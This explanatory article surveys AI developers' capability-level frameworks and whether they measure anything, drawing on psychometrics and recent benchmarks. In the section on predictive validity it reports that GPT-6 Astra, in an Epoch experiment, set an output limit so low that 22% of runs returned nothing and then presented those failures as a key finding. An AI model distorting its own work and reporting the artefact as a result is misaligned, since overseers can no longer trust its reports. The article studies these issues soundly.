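# Capability-level frameworks published by AI developers: their scientific status and their uses

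## What capability-level frameworks are

A capability-level framework is a published, ordered set of levels that an AI developer uses to describe how capable its systems are. A well-known example is the five-level scale that OpenAI showed staff at an all-hands meeting in July 2024 and that Bloomberg reported on July 11. Level 1 covers the chatbots of that year, and level 5 is AI that can do the work of an entire organization. Executives said OpenAI was at level 1 and on the cusp of level 2, "Reasoners". *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes a Reasoner as a system that can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.

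Like an instrument reading, the announcement gave a scale and OpenAI's position on it, with the next level close by. Goldman doubted that outsiders could do much with it. The list did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is central to OpenAI's stated mission, so nobody outside the company could tell how much closer level 2 would bring it to AGI.

Other developers have their own levels, some of which serve a different purpose. For example, a company can promise to tighten security or delay a release once a model reaches a given level.

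### Basic terms

A *model* is the trained system produced by running a learning algorithm over large amounts of data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 are models. ChatGPT is a product that runs on models. Most of the models that developers place on these scales are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text.

An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or somewhere to run code, to work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Better tools let the same model do more, which matters for any rating of its capability. Anthropic (2026) recalled that when it wrote its first safety levels in September 2023, large language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate computers.

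A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A *level* is a label that someone assigns to a model after looking at benchmark scores and often other evidence, such as expert opinion or a laboratory trial. Going from scores to a label takes judgement, and much of the argument about these frameworks concerns that step.

A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports the tests and safety assessment of a model, usually at release. The public often learns there which level the developer thinks the model has reached. The developer may be unsure. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI that does AI research. But it repeated a warning from the system cards of that model and its predecessor that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the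 threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### AGI, a disputed term

AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but more precise definitions conflict. One of the most familiar is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, compares nine prominent definitions. It credits the one based on economic value with focusing on what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside, and with offering a possible yardstick. But some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. A system also creates economic value only once somebody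 uses it, so a very able system that the law keeps out of the workplace might never qualify.

Whether AGI already exists depends on which of these definitions is used. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models of that year were already AGI because they could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are unreliable. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at level 1 of their own five-level scale. An older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits best at level 2, and the charter's definition fits best at level 4.

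OpenAI's definition of AGI also involves money. Goldman noted in 2024 that Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology covered only what came before AGI, and that OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The Information reported, according to a summary in The Decoder, that the two companies had also agreed that the systems would have to generate maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. Nothing in the charter's wording suggests such a figure. More recently, OpenAI has begun to speak of AGI in the present tense, and Axios quoted the company in the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Whether AGI has arrived depends on which definition is used.

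### Progress levels and capability thresholds

OpenAI's five levels are *progress levels*, which describe advance toward general or superhuman AI and require no action when a system reaches one. A *capability threshold* is a described ability that obliges the developer to apply stated safeguards once a model has it or may have it. OpenAI also has thresholds, in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, and one of them took effect in the summer of 2026.

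On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to the threshold's written description, a model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Although its evidence was preliminary, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal work with the model that fell short of the new controls, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

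After further evaluations, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, without its earlier hedge, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first of its models to get that label. OpenAI released the model two days later and described the strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions in its *Safety overview* (2026). The news in July 2024 that level 2 was near led to no comparable steps, and the five definitions did not require any.

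The two kinds of level also tend to differ in scope. Progress levels usually rate a system overall, whereas each threshold covers one hazard, so a model can pass the threshold for cyberattacks but not the one for AI research. The abilities they describe can still overlap. The fourth of OpenAI's progress levels is AI that can aid in invention, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a threshold for AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Both describe AI doing research, but the second is a capability threshold because Anthropic has written down what it will do when a model reaches it, including large security projects and outside review of its risk reports.

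Developers set these obligations for themselves and can change them. Anthropic's current policy, for example, separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

### The main frameworks

| Framework | Developer | First public | Kind | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
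| AI Safety Levels, in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | September 2023 | Capability thresholds | Tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities |
| Levels of AGI | Google DeepMind | November 2023 | Progress levels | Give researchers and policymakers a common language |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | December 2023 | Capability thresholds | Track dangerous abilities and plan the company's response |
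| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Capability thresholds | Detect dangerous abilities and prepare mitigations |
| Five levels | OpenAI | July 2024 | Progress levels | Track the company's progress toward AGI |

Morris and colleagues proposed the Levels of AGI to give people shared terms for comparing models, assessing risks and following progress. They rate a system by how well it performs relative to people and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Their precedent was the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, which they thought had made discussion of policy and progress clearer.

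OpenAI's five levels became public less formally, through a company document that Bloomberg reproduced. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists them as Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations, each with a definition of a few words.

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of capability thresholds, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The framework's principle is the if-then commitment, which requires certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) at first covered both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 it has covered only safeguards, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has kept the term for protections it already has in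 place, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models.

OpenAI says it created the Preparedness Framework as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning how to respond. The current version, *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), focuses on three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds, "High" for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for one that could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework, so a revision is coming.

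Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels". AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the four domains in which the first version set them: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The framework calls for the company to detect when a model reaches one of these levels and to have a mitigation plan ready. In version 3.1, in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added another type, "Tracked Capability Levels", in some domains.

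Google DeepMind and OpenAI each maintain both kinds of framework, one with progress levels and one with thresholds, so a reader who sees "level 3" or "critical level" in a news story has to check which kind is meant. Thresholds are more widely used than progress levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI. According to GovAI, threshold frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

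### Three separate questions

Arguments about these frameworks often mix up three questions. The first is whether the levels measure anything, that is, whether a model at a higher level has more of some property and whether two careful judges with the same evidence would assign the same level. The second is what developers and others use the levels for. The third is whether the levels can be useful even if they measure nothing.

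The reaction to OpenAI's five levels in 2024 included two separate complaints, one about measurement and one about use. Axios doubted the measurement. It suggested that AI companies might only be moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another", because "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI itself. Goldman was more interested in the use. She observed that being on the verge of level 2 makes a company look as though it is keeping up without leaping ahead in a way that might alarm people. A company could gain that advantage even if its measurement were sound, and it could publish a vague scale without wishing to impress anyone.

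Anthropic's February 2026 review of its own policy illustrates the third question. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would push its staff to treat safeguards as launch requirements and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give companies and governments a reason to act together. But measuring capabilities was harder than it had expected. In biology, its models began to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high, however. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

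Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, although nobody could say for certain that a model had crossed the threshold. The threshold therefore changed what the company did, and Anthropic says the policy led it to build better classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The threshold was much less useful for persuading others, because Anthropic says its own uncertainty about the levels left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

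## When a set of levels counts as a measurement

A thermometer measures temperature because its reading rises when the temperature does, and because anyone who reads it carefully gets the same figure. Numbering AI levels encourages readers to trust them in the same way. Most of the ways to check whether a set of levels deserves that trust come from psychologists, who have spent more than a century trying to measure abilities that nobody can see.

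### Definitions, classifications, measurements and forecasts

In the April 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether AGI already existed. Brockman replied, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there," and added that AGI would clearly arrive within the next couple of years. His answer combines four kinds of statement, each of which needs a different kind of support.

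A *definition* fixes what a word means. Brockman defined AGI, roughly, as AI that can handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. No test result can refute a definition, though a definition can be too vague to use. A *classification* puts a system into a category, as Brockman did by implying that the models of April 2026 were not yet AGI. It needs a *decision rule*, a stated procedure for turning test results into a level, or different people will classify the same system differently. A *measurement* assigns a value that tracks how much of a property something has. The figure "70-80%" looks like a measurement. A *forecast* makes a claim about the future that people can check when the date comes.

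Brockman presented the figure as a personal judgment, not as science. Asked about AGI, Brockman said the estimate rested on "my own personal definition" and that deciding where to draw the line was "more of a vibe" for now.

Even a real measurement can lead to claims of very different strength. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and so has a measured accuracy of 75%. Someone might conclude that the system can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Anyone can check the first conclusion by giving the system the exercises. The second needs far more evidence, because mathematical reasoning is a *construct*, a property that researchers cannot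 observe directly and have to infer from tests.

Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of rejecting a test because it cannot support the broadest claim. Olympiad results may be good evidence about performance on textbook problems even if they are weak evidence about reasoning in general. But most labels in capability-level frameworks, such as OpenAI's "Reasoners", refer to constructs, so they need stronger evidence than a claim about textbook problems does.

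### Four types of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens defined measurement in 1946 as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. This definition is broad enough to include the numbers on football shirts. Critics such as the psychologist Joel Michell have objected that real measurement requires evidence that the property comes in amounts. Stevens also sorted scales into four types by how much information their numbers carry, which is useful for judging a set of levels under either definition.

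| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that keep this information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same or different | Any new set of distinct labels | Shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Also which comes first | Any change that keeps the order | Places in a race |
| Interval | Also how large the differences are | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Degrees Celsius |
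| Ratio | Also how many times larger one is than another | Multiplying by a positive number | Length in metres |

The third column gives a test of whether a statement makes sense on a scale, which is whether the statement stays true when the numbers are changed in a permitted way. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C fails the test, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Calling four metres twice as long as two metres passes, because the ratio is the same in feet.

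A set of levels is at best an *ordinal scale*, which gives the order of its values but not the size of the steps between them. Suppose that a company's best model is at level 4 of 5. The company might announce that it is 80% of the way to the top. But the labels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100 would give the same order, and with those labels the model is 10% of the way. Counting from the bottom level instead of from zero gives 75% with the first labels and 9% with the second. The definitions of the levels give no reason to prefer one set of labels, so claims such as "70 to 80 percent of the way to AGI" and "more than halfway" have no meaning on an ordinal scale.

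Brockman did not mention OpenAI's five levels, and the figure may have referred to something else. If it meant that AI can do 70 to 80% of the tasks on some list, it would be a meaningful proportion, but Brockman would have to say which tasks were on the list and how to decide that a model can do one. Even then, the percentage would not show how far away AGI was, because the last fifth of the tasks might take longer than all the others. In September 2026 the newsletter Latent Space reported that Brockman was saying AGI had arrived. Without a scale, nobody can tell whether the models had gained the remaining 20 to 30% in five months or Brockman had changed what he counted as AGI.

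Some AI scores give more information than a ranking. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with one made by a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5 therefore succeeded on about two and a half times as many projects, but that does not mean it is two and a half times as capable.

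The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is harder to classify. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The zero point of the index is a convention, as it is for Celsius, so dividing one score by another is meaningless. Differences between scores can be informative, but only if the index's statistical model is good.

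Grades are ordinal, so teachers break Stevens's rules whenever they average them. Stevens conceded that such calculations are often useful, and universities can defend grade averages by showing that they predict how students do later. There is no similar evidence that scores expressed as a percentage of the way to AGI predict later outcomes.

### Several abilities, one level

Even ranking systems is hard when they have several abilities. Suppose tests rate two systems from 0 to 100 on reasoning, memory and learning.

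| System | Reasoning | Memory | Learning | Plain average | Average with reasoning at 70% and the others at 15% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 57.75 |

B scores higher on the plain average, but A scores much higher if reasoning counts for 70%. If memory and learning share the remaining weight equally, the two systems tie when reasoning counts for three sevenths, or about 43%, and A is ahead at any higher weight. The right weight depends on what someone wants the system for, so it can't be determined from the test results.

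Without weights, the scores support only a *partial order*. One system ranks above another if it does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. A third system that scored 50, 15 and 30 would rank below both A and B, whatever the weights. A and B cannot be ranked against each other. The advantage of this method is that it needs only ordinal scores. An average needs more than ordinal scores because it treats ten points of memory as worth a fixed number of points of reasoning.

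Leading models can be in the same position as A and B. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the version of the index that covers only mathematics, but on the version for software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematician and a software company could therefore correctly rank the two models in opposite orders.

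Any framework that gives a system one overall level therefore contains weights, even if its developer never writes them down. A developer could use the score of the weakest ability as the overall score, which would give A a 20 and B a 50. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" defines most of its levels by percentiles of skilled adults and requires a system to meet a given standard across most tasks, so someone has to choose the tasks. Capability thresholds have less of this problem because each one covers a single hazard. A developer can also avoid choosing weights by publishing a *capability profile*, which gives a separate score for each of several abilities.

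### Whether each level includes the ones below it

Numbered levels suggest that a system at level 4 can also do everything that levels 1 to 3 describe. In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman worked out how to test questionnaires for the same property. If a survey asks people whether they are taller than 150, 160 and 170 centimetres, anyone who says yes to 170 will say yes to the other two, so the number of yeses is enough to reconstruct every answer. A scale with this pattern is called *cumulative*, and Guttman tested how closely real answers match it.

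To apply the test to AI levels, researchers would record whether each system passes or fails each level, including levels above the one its developer assigned. They would count each system's passes and write down the results it should have if the levels are cumulative. A system with two passes should have passed levels 1 and 2. Each result that differs from the expected one is an error, and the formula is:

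coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − (errors ÷ responses)

By convention, the coefficient has to be at least 0.90. Here are results for five invented systems:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Passes | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 | 0 |
| Q | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 | 0 |
| R | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 | 0 |
| S | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 2 | 2 |
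| T | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4 | 0 |

System S passed level 3 without passing level 2. A system with two passes should have passed levels 1 and 2, so S's results at levels 2 and 3 are both errors. That makes 2 errors in 20 responses and a coefficient of 0.90, which is just enough. If T had failed level 2 as well, there would have been two more errors and a coefficient of 0.80. Some researchers instead count the fewest changes that would make a system's results cumulative. S needs only one change, which gives 0.95 for the original table, so a coefficient means little unless its author explains how errors were counted.

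The coefficient is also easy to inflate. All five systems pass level 1, so level 1 cannot produce an error. Someone who ignored the order of the levels and guessed the more common result at each one would get 15 of the 20 responses right, so the baseline is 0.75, not zero. Adding a level 5 that no system has reached would raise the coefficient from 0.90 to 0.92 without adding any evidence about the order of the levels. AI frameworks are prone to this because their lowest level often describes what every current model can do and their highest describes what none can.

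AI abilities may not form a ladder. Brockman told Kantrowitz that current AI is "very jagged", meaning that it is superhuman at many tasks but still struggles with some that any person finds basic. Developers usually order their levels by what seems hard for people, but different tasks may be hard for models. For example, a model might contribute to an original discovery, which OpenAI places at level 4, without being a reliable agent, which is level 3.

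### Three accounts of construct validity

Levels can be perfectly cumulative and still measure the wrong thing. A series of increasingly difficult vocabulary tests would probably do well on Guttman's test, but calling its steps "levels of reasoning" would not make them a measure of reasoning. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of construct validity from psychology and asks which one suits language models.

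In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. In human psychology, for instance, researchers expect good reasoners to have good working memory, and expect reasoning to be largely independent of emotional intelligence. On their account, a reasoning test is valid if its scores fit these expectations.

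Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the test itself to the conclusions people draw from its scores. Anyone who uses a score has to lay out the steps from the score to the conclusion and support each one. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using the score. The conclusion matters in Anthropic's biology tests, for example, because a fail supported the claim that the risk was low, but a pass did not establish that it was high.

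Denny Borsboom and colleagues gave the simplest and most demanding account of validity in 2004. A test is valid only if the property it measures exists and differences in that property cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes its liquid expand. To call OpenAI's "Reasoners" level valid by the same standard, one would need to show that a model has something that amounts to reasoning ability and that this ability produces its answers.

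Freiesleben thinks nobody can yet show this for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look inside models for the parts that produce particular behaviour, have found mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition or recalling facts about Paris, but not for an ability as broad as reasoning. A strict follower of Borsboom could therefore stop attributing capabilities to models, but Freiesleben rejects that as too restrictive because words such as "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

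Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane include so much in validity, including the ethics of using a test, that it becomes hard to say when anyone has established it. They also offer little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need the support of a nomological network.

That leaves Cronbach and Meehl, and Freiesleben turns their account into a procedure with four steps:

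1. Before writing any test, set out the network: which tasks make up the capability, how much each counts, and how the capability should relate to others.
2. Build a benchmark for each task and check it. The questions should represent the task, models should not have seen them in training, and two separate benchmarks for the same task should agree. Where people use the scores to predict something in the real world, the predictions should come true.
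3. Combine the task scores into a capability score, then check that it correlates with the capabilities it should and not with the ones it shouldn't.
4. Where the results conflict with the network, revise the tests or the network.

Freiesleben suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities as a starting network. The theory groups narrow tasks into broad abilities such as reasoning and explains the links between those abilities by a general factor.

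This theory describes people rather than language models, but Freiesleben argues that it is the right place to begin because the public will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, and that researchers can change it as evidence comes in. They may have to, because some studies suggest that language models can reason very well with very poor working memory, a combination that the human theory does not predict. This could mean that the tests are bad or that the theory does not fit models, and researchers cannot tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because machine-learning researchers have only recently begun to check their benchmarks this way.

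Borsboom had two objections to networks in general: that relations to other terms rarely fix the meaning of a psychological term, and that correlations are never enough to establish validity. Freiesleben answers the first by arguing that psychologists have had to use thin networks because it is hard to get the same people to sit dozens of tests, whereas it is easy to run dozens of benchmarks on the same models. Freiesleben's answer to the second is that real causes would produce correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least necessary for validity. If there are no such causes, a good fit still gives some justification for using the vocabulary.

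The first answer is weaker than it seems. Newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across a leaderboard, even if they are meant to test unrelated abilities. Researchers can always run more benchmarks, but they have few models that differ in ways that would help separate one ability from another. They could reduce this problem by comparing models of similar age and size.

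Progress levels seem to need the kind of validation Cronbach and Meehl ask for, because the main uncertainty is what "reasoner" or "general intelligence" means. The case for Messick and Kane's inferential account is stronger for capability thresholds, because a developer has to justify basing safeguards on the test result. Freiesleben allows for this, and expects the inferential account to become more useful as attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

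### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Existing benchmarks often fall short of all three accounts. For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences. The reviewers looked at how each benchmark's makers defined what they wanted to measure, how they chose the tasks and scoring, and what they concluded from the results.

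About half of the benchmarks covered abstract ideas with vague or contested definitions, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Some 27% relied on convenience sampling, meaning their makers used whatever material was easy to get. One example in the review is questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions may not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Freiesleben cites the review for another problem: many benchmarks also measure unrelated abilities. For instance, a logic puzzle whose answer must be in a complicated format partly tests whether a model can follow formatting rules.

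Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. This is a serious weakness for anyone turning scores into levels. Suppose a level requires 75% and a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions. If the questions are a random sample of the task, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the usual 95% range runs from about 72% to 88%, so the model may well be below the cut-off. If the model correctly answered 80% of 1,000 questions, the range would be roughly 77.5% to 82.5%, which would remove most of the doubt.

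The review's eight recommendations overlap a good deal with Freiesleben's procedure. They include defining the phenomenon first, testing for it alone, checking whether models have already seen the questions, and analysing models' errors. The figures describe benchmarks published at conferences, which outsiders can examine. Developers often assign levels with private tests, which may be better or worse.

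### Whether scores predict real work

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score or level predicts performance outside the test. It is the easiest kind of validity to explain to people deciding whether to buy or regulate a model. Epoch AI tested it in autumn 2026 by giving models some of Epoch's own work.

In the first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They were also close together on the Epoch index, so in October the index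 looked like a fair guide.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. An employer choosing between them by index score would have seen no reason to prefer either. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

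In October, Hong and colleagues gave several reasons why models' benchmark results can differ from their performance at work. Benchmark makers often want to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the test. At Epoch, models did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding than on those that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

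One gap between two models is limited evidence against the index. The tasks came from a single organisation, and with as few as 11 tasks, a few bad results can move an average a long way. Both models were also at the very top, and a benchmark index could separate strong models from weak ones while failing to separate the leaders. Similarly, height is a good predictor of who can play basketball in the general population but a much poorer one among professionals, who are nearly all tall. This is still a problem for levels, because developers most often announce a new level when a model is at the frontier, which is where the index did worst.

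Hong and colleagues point out that a rubric score of 65% does not mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. They also say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every October submission if a person had handed it in. The Remote Labor Index counts a project only if the whole result is good enough. Under a rule like that, the leading models' October score would have been zero. A developer could truthfully report either number for the same work, so a level means little until its decision rule is public.

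## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI only partly specify how to decide which level a system has reached. A system is a "Competent AGI", for example, if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Anyone could in principle make that comparison, but Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks or say how many count as "most", and they openly left both questions for later.

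They made the proposal in a position paper, which argues for a view rather than reporting an experiment. It appeared online in November 2023 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. In September 2025 they renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", a term from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from systems at that level. They did not update their ratings of AI systems, which still date from September 2023.

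### Six principles

After comparing nine definitions of AGI, Morris and colleagues concluded that a good one should follow six principles:

1. Look at capabilities, not processes. A system doesn't have to be conscious or think the way people do.
2. Require both generality and performance. A system has to do many things and do them well.
3. Count cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities make a system more general, but AGI does not require them.
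4. Look at potential, not deployment. A system that can do the work qualifies even if nobody uses it.
5. Use realistic tasks. Tests should resemble things that people value in real life, even if those are hard to score automatically. The technical term is *ecological validity*.
6. Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

The levels are much easier to apply because they consider only capabilities. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", one of the nine definitions, requires a machine to have a mind, and scientists do not agree on how to test for that. Testers also do not have to meet Borsboom's strict standard of validity, since they can compare a model's essays with people's essays without first finding "writing ability" inside the model. However, a level supports claims about untested tasks only if the tested tasks are representative of them.

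The fourth and fifth principles are harder to follow together. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But they added that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the instructions needed to get its best results. Skilled users were selling such instructions online. The Expert rating reflects the system's potential, but a tester interested in realistic use would choose Competent.

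### The grid

The levels form a grid. The rows show a system's *performance* relative to people, and the columns show its *generality*, the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
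| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the minimum it achieves on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at a few. A system that reaches the 90th percentile has also reached the 50th, so the levels from Competent upwards are cumulative by definition, provided the tasks stay the same. They therefore cannot fail Guttman's test, and passing it would not be evidence that AI abilities develop in a particular order.

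Level 1 compares a system with unskilled people, while level 2 compares it with skilled ones. Level 1 therefore covers a very wide range of systems, including both one that barely matches an untrained person and one that is brilliant at almost half the tasks and mediocre at the others.

Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of September 2023 at level 1, "Emerging AGI". They judged these models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. They did not derive the rating from test scores, and they called all the placements in the grid approximate. Some placements of narrow systems are also debatable. For example, Deep Blue is at level 4, although it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, while the chess program Stockfish is at level 5.

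*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for having only two columns for generality. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five levels instead. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but the table that people use to rate systems reduces it to two categories. It has no place for a model that can do every kind of office work and nothing else.

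### Levels of autonomy

How much a system can do and how much people let it do are separate matters, so Morris and colleagues give autonomy its own scale:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that makes it likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
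| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and an AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

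More capable AI makes higher autonomy possible, but people may still prefer less of it, for example when they want to learn something or enjoy doing the task themselves. The risks vary with the level of autonomy. Morris and colleagues associate using AI as a consultant with too much trust in it, and using it as an agent with misalignment (AI pursuing goals its users did not intend) and concentration of power.

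The last column contains predictions, and the one about agents now looks too cautious. Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous agents to become likely two levels above Competent AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, mentions an AI project that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It also mentions AI that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel without human direction. Yet Genewein and colleagues do not think that current models are general enough to be Competent AGI.

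Morris and colleagues could defend their prediction in two ways. They assumed that a true agent stays aligned without constant oversight and knows when to consult people, which today's agents may not do. They also expected uneven abilities to allow more autonomy on particular tasks. Both points are reasonable, but together they make the prediction hard to refute.

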